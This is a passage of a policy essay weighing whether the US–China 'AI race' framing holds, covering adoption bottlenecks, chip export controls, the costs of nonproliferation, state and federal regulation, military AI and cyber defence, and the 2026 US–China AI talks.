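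Their main argument requires only AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI. They expect AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and AI companies have the skill to use each new model immediately and face little regulation that would stop them. If A's model in the illustration improves by a fifth each year while B's stays the same, A's gain rises from 1.2 per cent to 1.44 per cent after one year and 1.73 per cent after two. A overtakes B after two years, even though B still uses AI for 50 per cent more work than A does.

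Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment but expects progress to become very fast, which is enough for a lead to grow. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that there are bottlenecks outside the technology. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, and new drugs and economic policies need tests on real people. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Alexander and his colleagues reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less experience. They also think a superintelligence could help governments cut red tape.

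The point about teenagers weakens the driving example. It applies less to drug trials, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients however clever they are. So a lead that grew inside AI companies could take years to show up in the wider economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about national advantage if that means economic growth. Their case is weaker if a government could gain a decisive advantage from a few users in its laboratories and armed forces. Ding's theory does not support them there, because it leaves out military power.

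### Adoption needs chips too

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy and a former technology coordinator on Biden's National Security Council, accepts that adoption matters. In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he described three races: to build the most capable models, to spread a country's technology around the world, and to adopt AI at home. He thinks export controls help with all three. "The more we succeed in adoption, the more compute you'll need," he said of adoption by companies and national security agencies.

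A developer trains a model once but needs chips every time somebody uses it. A country short of chips may therefore have an excellent model but be unable to run it for everyone who wants it. In the formula, the shortage limits the share of work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument when they recommend a better power grid on the grounds that it would help run models as well as train them.

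AI use in China has so far grown quickly despite the chip shortage. The official number of users rose by more than a third in the year to June 2026, and people used AI assistants and office tools more than twice as often as a year earlier. China's computing capacity for AI grew by 177 per cent over the same period, according to official figures reported by Wang (2026) in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Wire China that Chinese companies were keeping pace by using much less compute more efficiently.

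But two-minute conversations with a chatbot need little compute. An agent that works for hours on a company's software or accounts needs far more, and the AI Plus targets are for agents. China may have to meet them largely with its own chips, and people in the industry told Asia Society that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best. Chhabra's argument is therefore stronger for China's planned use of AI than for its current use.

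The four stages suggest that if firms need decades to reorganise around AI, a few years without enough chips will do them little harm. Chhabra himself sees almost no chance of stopping China from eventually making its own advanced chips, and he expects America's hardware advantage to last for "the next several years". He considers those years crucial because, in 2025, he expected transformative AI within three years. If he is right, a shortage now could do China great harm. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly economies change, China will probably have the chips before most of its firms know how to use them.

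## Does acting on the race framing do harm?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that one way of trying to hold a lead in AI models does harm. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, leaves society less safe. Their argument is about such limits in general and doesn't mention China, so applying it to the race framing is partly inference. It applies when the framing leads a government to restrict who can have AI, but not when it leads a government to cut regulation or build power stations.

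### The costs of nonproliferation

If fewer companies sell models, more applications depend on each model, and attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of those applications. The essay's example is Microsoft Windows, which was so common in the 2000s that it became a favourite target for worms.

Suppose, for illustration, that any model has a 10 per cent chance each year of containing a flaw that criminals exploit. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that everyone is affected at once. If ten models split the market evenly and their flaws are unrelated, the average share of users affected is still 10 per cent, but the chance that at least half of all users are affected in the same year is only about one in 600. The benefit shrinks if developers distil each other's models or start from the same open-weight model, because their products may then share flaws.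 Open-weight models also have a drawback that Windows did not. Microsoft could send its customers a patch, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that a government relying on keeping advanced models scarce will neglect the other defences it would need if somebody leaked a model's weights or a hostile state learned to train its own. Most of these defences are mundane, such as email filters, software updates and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Safety research would also suffer, because only researchers at a few companies would have deep access to the best models. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, they compared nonproliferation to a dam. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could break it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

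They expect enforcement to become harsher as the know-how spreads. A government that began by restricting chips would have to require licences for new models, then restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption, which included export controls, a proposal for compulsory back doors and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

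Events since the first big chip controls in 2022 only partly support this prediction. The United States has extended the controls to cover remote use of chips, but it has not banned open-weight models, and the White House's 2025 plan encourages them. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. That is a poor example because the dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's model, not about keeping the model from spreading.

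How much these costs count against the race framing depends on what its supporters mean by winning. According to Transformer, Biden's officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, and they used chips to hold China back. The argument against nonproliferation applies directly to that approach. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, instead defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That goal is close to the opposite of nonproliferation. But if it succeeded, much of the world would depend on a few American suppliers, and the Windows problem would return.

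### Would countries compete by being careless?

Narayanan and Kapoor think countries have less reason than companies to cut corners on AI safety because, as with nuclear power, most accidents would happen at home. If they are right, a government that wants its AI industry to win has a selfish reason to keep it safe.

Nuclear power is a less comforting example than this suggests, because the Soviet Union's carelessness also harmed other countries. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe in 1986, and Italy closed its nuclear plants after Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums the next year. Governments also don't always act on harm at home. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to respond. A car crash is easy to blame on the car, but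 researchers still disagree about how social media affects its users. According to the essay, some uses of AI will resemble cars and others will resemble social media. When AI resembles social media, local harm may put little pressure on a government to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that carelessness is bad for business comes from self-driving cars, where cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. They believe safety helped Waymo succeed. But the comparison covers only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, had an aggressive record and was still in business when they wrote, though it faced lawsuits and regulators. Alphabet's money may also explain both Waymo's patience and its survival.

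The essay credits the constant threat of losing a licence, as Cruise did, with keeping the other car companies in check. The comparison between companies and countries is also limited here, because no regulator can revoke a country's licence. The car companies are good evidence that a government can stop a race to the bottom among firms if it wants to, but weak evidence about whether a government that fears China will want to.

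### Has the rhetoric weakened regulation?

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that "shrill" talk of a race had slowed regulation, since American states had introduced 700 AI bills the year before. They also saw no rush to adopt AI carelessly. The number of bills introduced is a weak test, because opponents of regulation use the rhetoric to stop bills from becoming law. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reports. The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that many of the bill's opponents thought the government was exceeding its authority.

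A year later, supporters of a more ambitious goal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, used the same rhetoric. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a technology trade group who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements for it made the same argument. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again on the ground that America was in a race with its adversaries.

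The states kept legislating anyway. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* counted three major proposals in Congress in December 2026, none of which has passed. Each would create a federal regulator, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

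Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement therefore holds up well for the states and less well for the federal government. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had made companies report on safety, and Congress has not replaced it with a binding law. Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right, but R1 came out on the day Trump revoked the order, so it cannot have been his reason. The race with China was at least partly a justification for something the administration already wanted to do, so it is hard to say how much regulation the rhetoric has prevented.

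The evidence on careless adoption has changed more. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to build AI into a variety of its systems. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that an AI system may not do what people intend. Because the order is about using AI rather than inventing it, it is the kind of sign that Narayanan and Kapoor said in April 2025 they had not seen. Their essay leaves out the military, so the order doesn't strictly refute them, but it shows a senior official accepting more risk for the sake of speed.

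Arbel and Tokson, law professors at the universities of Alabama and Utah, also reject the idea that either country can win an AI race. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, they think the rhetoric is already damaging safety, with much of the damage occurring inside AI companies. A developer that believes delay will help China has a reason to do less testing, and even one that doesn't believe this can use it as an excuse. Arbel and Tokson argue that without a race, companies would still compete but would test more carefully, if only to avoid being sued. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about the development stage because they think the risks arise mainly when people put AI to use.

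Arbel and Tokson's mechanism is plausible, but they don't show how much testing the race has displaced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be under pressure to release models quickly even if China had no AI industry. If companies are using China as an excuse, they could find another one.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race can create one. Each country reads the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. Liu and Widder found an example in the official reactions to DeepSeek, which had trained its model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. A congressional committee treated DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls were leaking, which favours tightening them. China's state news agency concluded that the controls had failed and that Chinese firms should innovate on their own. Both reactions encourage more of the behaviour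 that worries the other side. But a rivalry that escalates this way can still have begun with a real conflict of interests.

### Military AI and cyberattacks

The 2025 essay excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. The May 2026 essay also concedes that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. These two exceptions are the main reasons people concerned with national security want a lead. Hospitals and factories change slowly, which gives a country with weaker models time to catch up, but a hacker can use a better tool the day it comes out, and a general can order an army to adopt one.

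Alexandr Wang, while head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest "wins". Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, so Wang had a commercial reason to make this argument. Amodei has proposed that a group of allied countries build up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Under his plan, authoritarian countries could share in AI's economic benefits if they became democracies, and would otherwise face a superior military. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these three men was responding to Narayanan and Kapoor. Thompson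 was, and he raised cyberattacks and biological weapons but not war between the great powers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply on cyberattacks. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that for years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. The two admit that such transitions do damage. When computer worms were new, fifteen-year-olds brought down some of the biggest shopping sites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended today. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that restricting access to the best models might help in the short run.

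A lead helps defenders, but only those who can use the time. Suppose American defenders get a new ability to find flaws four months before attackers do. A software company that fixes its products within two weeks will be safe. A hospital that updates its computers once a year has only about a one in three chance of doing so in time. Doubling the lead to eight months would raise that to about two in three, but updating every month would protect the hospital without a longer lead. The hospital's case is a strong argument for spending on resilience, but it doesn't show that the lead is worthless, since the software company needs at least two weeks of it.

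Narayanan and Kapoor offer no reply on war. The best available reply comes from Arbel and Tokson, who argue that military know-how also spreads, and that a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival. Even very advanced AI might not achieve that, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. And if China believed that America was about to gain an AI capable of this, it might strike first. Wang's own remark also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because integrating technology into an army is closer to adoption than to invention.

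This reply works better against the hope of permanent dominance than against the wish to be ahead if a war breaks out. A one-year lead could matter a great deal if war came that year. Arbel and Tokson concede that America's lead in stealth aircraft has lasted for decades, which they attribute to industrial capacity and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. They think AI is different because its methods spread through papers and people. That is true of chatbots, but a fleet of autonomous drones also needs factories, so a lead in drones may be more like the lead in stealth aircraft.

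### What the US–China talks produced

The 2025 essay says international cooperation "must also play an important role" in preventing a careless race between countries, but doesn't say what that cooperation should involve. There is some evidence that the race framing makes cooperation harder. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

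After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments still announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

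The incident channel could be useful, since a government that suffers an AI accident may need to quickly convince the other that it was not an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent expected the dialogue to also cover methods for testing advanced models before release.

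Trump limited what the talks could achieve. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most direct evidence that the race framing does harm, because Trump himself gave American leadership as his reason for holding back on safety measures. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

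The Shenzhen meeting produced a pledge on military AI, the subject that Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this. But in the same sentence he described a weaker promise, that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The weaker version could allow a drone to choose and attack a single target without human approval. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).
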